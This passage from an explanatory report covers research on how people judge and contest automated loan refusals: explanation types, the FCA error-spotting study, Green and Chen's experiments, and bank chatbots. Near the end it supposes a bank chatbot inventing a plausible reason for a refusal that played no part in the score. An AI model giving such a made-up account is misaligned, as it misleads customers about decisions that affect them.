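- statistics about people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

The second kind is a counterfactual explanation. In interviews with 19 people, some accepted a refusal more readily if it included a realistic way to do better. One approved of a bank that refused a loan but explained that £2,000 more income would have been enough. Statistics about groups gave people nothing to act on. Some participants objected to any explanation based on other people's behaviour, and the paper's title quotes one of these objections.

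Two online experiments followed. In the first, 325 people in five groups judged 12 cases each. One group saw no explanations, and each of the others saw a single kind throughout. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. In the second, 65 people saw one applicant refused by four lenders, each with a different kind of explanation. The differences were clearer, and people tended to find the comparison with a similar past customer least fair. People may notice the form of an explanation mainly when they can compare it with others, as someone applying to several banks could.

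Across the cases, people who found the process fair also tended to think the person deserved the result (a correlation of 0.69). Understanding the process was less strongly correlated with finding it fair (0.40). The participants were judging invented cases, so the results might differ for people who needed the money. The experiments measured whether decisions seemed fair, so a bank could use the results to choose the explanation that provokes the fewest complaints, but they can't show which explanation would help someone find a mistake.

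The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a test of error-spotting by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Two decisions were right. The other three were refusals that contained different errors:

- The algorithm used wrong data. It counted a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
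- It relied too much on one factor. It refused someone who earned £180,000 and used little of their available credit, solely because of debt collection.
- It ignored an important factor, in this case an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The table gives the approximate share of correct judgements.

| Explanation | Wrong data | One factor dominates | Factor ignored | All five cases |
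|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| The factors it used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| A mixture of the two | 94% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| The mixture plus the exact rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at spotting faults in its reasoning, and adding the exact rule worsened their performance most. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may hide the error, or that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it but not whether the rule makes sense. In the worked example, an applicant might confirm that 90 − 40 + 0 equals 50 without asking whether one missed payment should take 20 points off her score.

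People did not notice that they were doing worse. Of those who saw only the available data, 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision and 62% thought they had enough information. Among those who saw the exact rule, the figures were about 76% and 78%. Those who saw which factors mattered understood the algorithm better in one respect, since they were better at naming the most important factor, but they caught fewer of its errors. This resembles the earlier experiments in which explanations increased overreliance.

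These results do not show that lenders should explain less. Every participant got some explanation, so the study did not compare explanations with a bare refusal. The average score also depends on the mix of cases. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%. When the algorithm's reasoning was at fault, the correct answer came from the researchers' simplified model of who would default, and a cautious person could reasonably side with an algorithm that treated debt collection as a risk. The finding about wrong data is firmer, because participants could check the explanation against the applicant's profile. Whichever kind of explanation they saw, more than nine in ten caught that error, which is a good reason to show applicants the data the lender used.

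### How people use a score when they judge loans

If an applicant contests an automated refusal, a bank employee may review it with the algorithm's estimate on the screen. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how well people use such estimates. They trained a model on loans that Lending Club issued in 2015, then recruited 732 online workers. Each worker read 40 profiles and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points.

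The workers earned more for better estimates. The researchers scored each one as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if she defaults.

| What the workers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's estimate, with the outcome revealed after each loan | 0.779 |
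| The algorithm's estimate | 0.802 |
| Their own estimate first, then the algorithm's | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.823 |

The algorithm's advice helped most when people made their own estimate first, as with cognitive forcing. Their first estimates were also better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its advice on earlier loans. Adding an explanation, or filling in the algorithm's estimate as the default answer, did not give significantly different results from showing the estimate alone.

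The scores are less impressive than they look. About 26% of the loans in the sample ended in default. Someone who knew this and answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have averaged about 0.81. That is higher than the score of people who had the algorithm's advice in its plain form, and not far below the algorithm's own score.

Learning whether borrowers repaid made people worse at estimating risk, although feedback helped the students who discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. This is probably because a reasoning question has a right answer, while a borrower with a 20% risk of default will usually repay, so one outcome is little evidence of whether an estimate was good. After the first loan, people who got feedback started answering 0% almost three times as often, as if they had to guess what each borrower would do.

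People also could not tell how well they or the algorithm were doing. In two versions of the loan task, the more confident people were, the worse they did. Explanations did lead people to rely more on the algorithm's better estimates, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Green and Chen could not test for racial bias in the loan task because the Lending Club data did not include race. They found it in a parallel experiment in which 1,156 people estimated whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's usual estimate, participants who saw it in its plain form moved halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's shrank that gap by about four fifths. Human review can therefore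 add bias that would not appear in the algorithm's own statistics, though the experiment did not test whether the same happens with loans.

*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a talk by Chen on her work with Green, reports that seeing risk scores also made people more averse to risk. A loan officer who reacted this way might refuse applicants she would otherwise have approved at the same estimated risk. However, all these participants were laypeople, without a loan officer's training and experience.

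### When a chatbot handles the complaint

A refused applicant may first have to ask the bank's chatbot her questions. Bank chatbots were common before the current generation of language models. In a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the CFPB estimated that 37% of Americans had used one in the previous year. It warned that chatbots could give inaccurate information and leave customers stuck in repetitive exchanges, unable to reach a person.

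After introducing an AI voice bot, Australia's Commonwealth Bank decided to cut 45 customer service jobs. It reversed the decision in August 2025 and admitted that it had not properly considered whether the jobs were redundant. The staff union said that calls had been increasing. The case doesn't show how often the bot gave wrong answers.

A chatbot without access to the credit decision may explain a refusal with a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, that played no part in the score. The customer would find this error hard to detect, and she might spend a year building a credit history while the false missed payment stayed on her file. A safer chatbot would retrieve the recorded reasons and the data behind them, and calculate any counterfactual with the bank's actual formula. If it cannot, it should say so and pass her on. An American lender that let its chatbot invent reasons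 would also risk breaching its duty to give accurate ones.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to test their communications with customers where appropriate. The experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests testing whether customers can spot a wrong refusal after talking to a chatbot, because asking whether they feel well informed would overstate how well it informs them.

Some customers will want to talk to a person, however good the chatbot is. One of the people interviewed by Binns and colleagues complained that with an automated system, "there's no sense of negotiation". When a company in the EU makes a fully automated decision in connection with a contract or with the customer's consent, the GDPR entitles the customer to human intervention and a chance to contest the result, so a second chatbot would not be enough. The bank also needs to give the human reviewer the power to change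 the decision and time to read the file. Green and Chen's results suggest that the reviewer should see the applicant's documents first, and the score only after making their own estimate.
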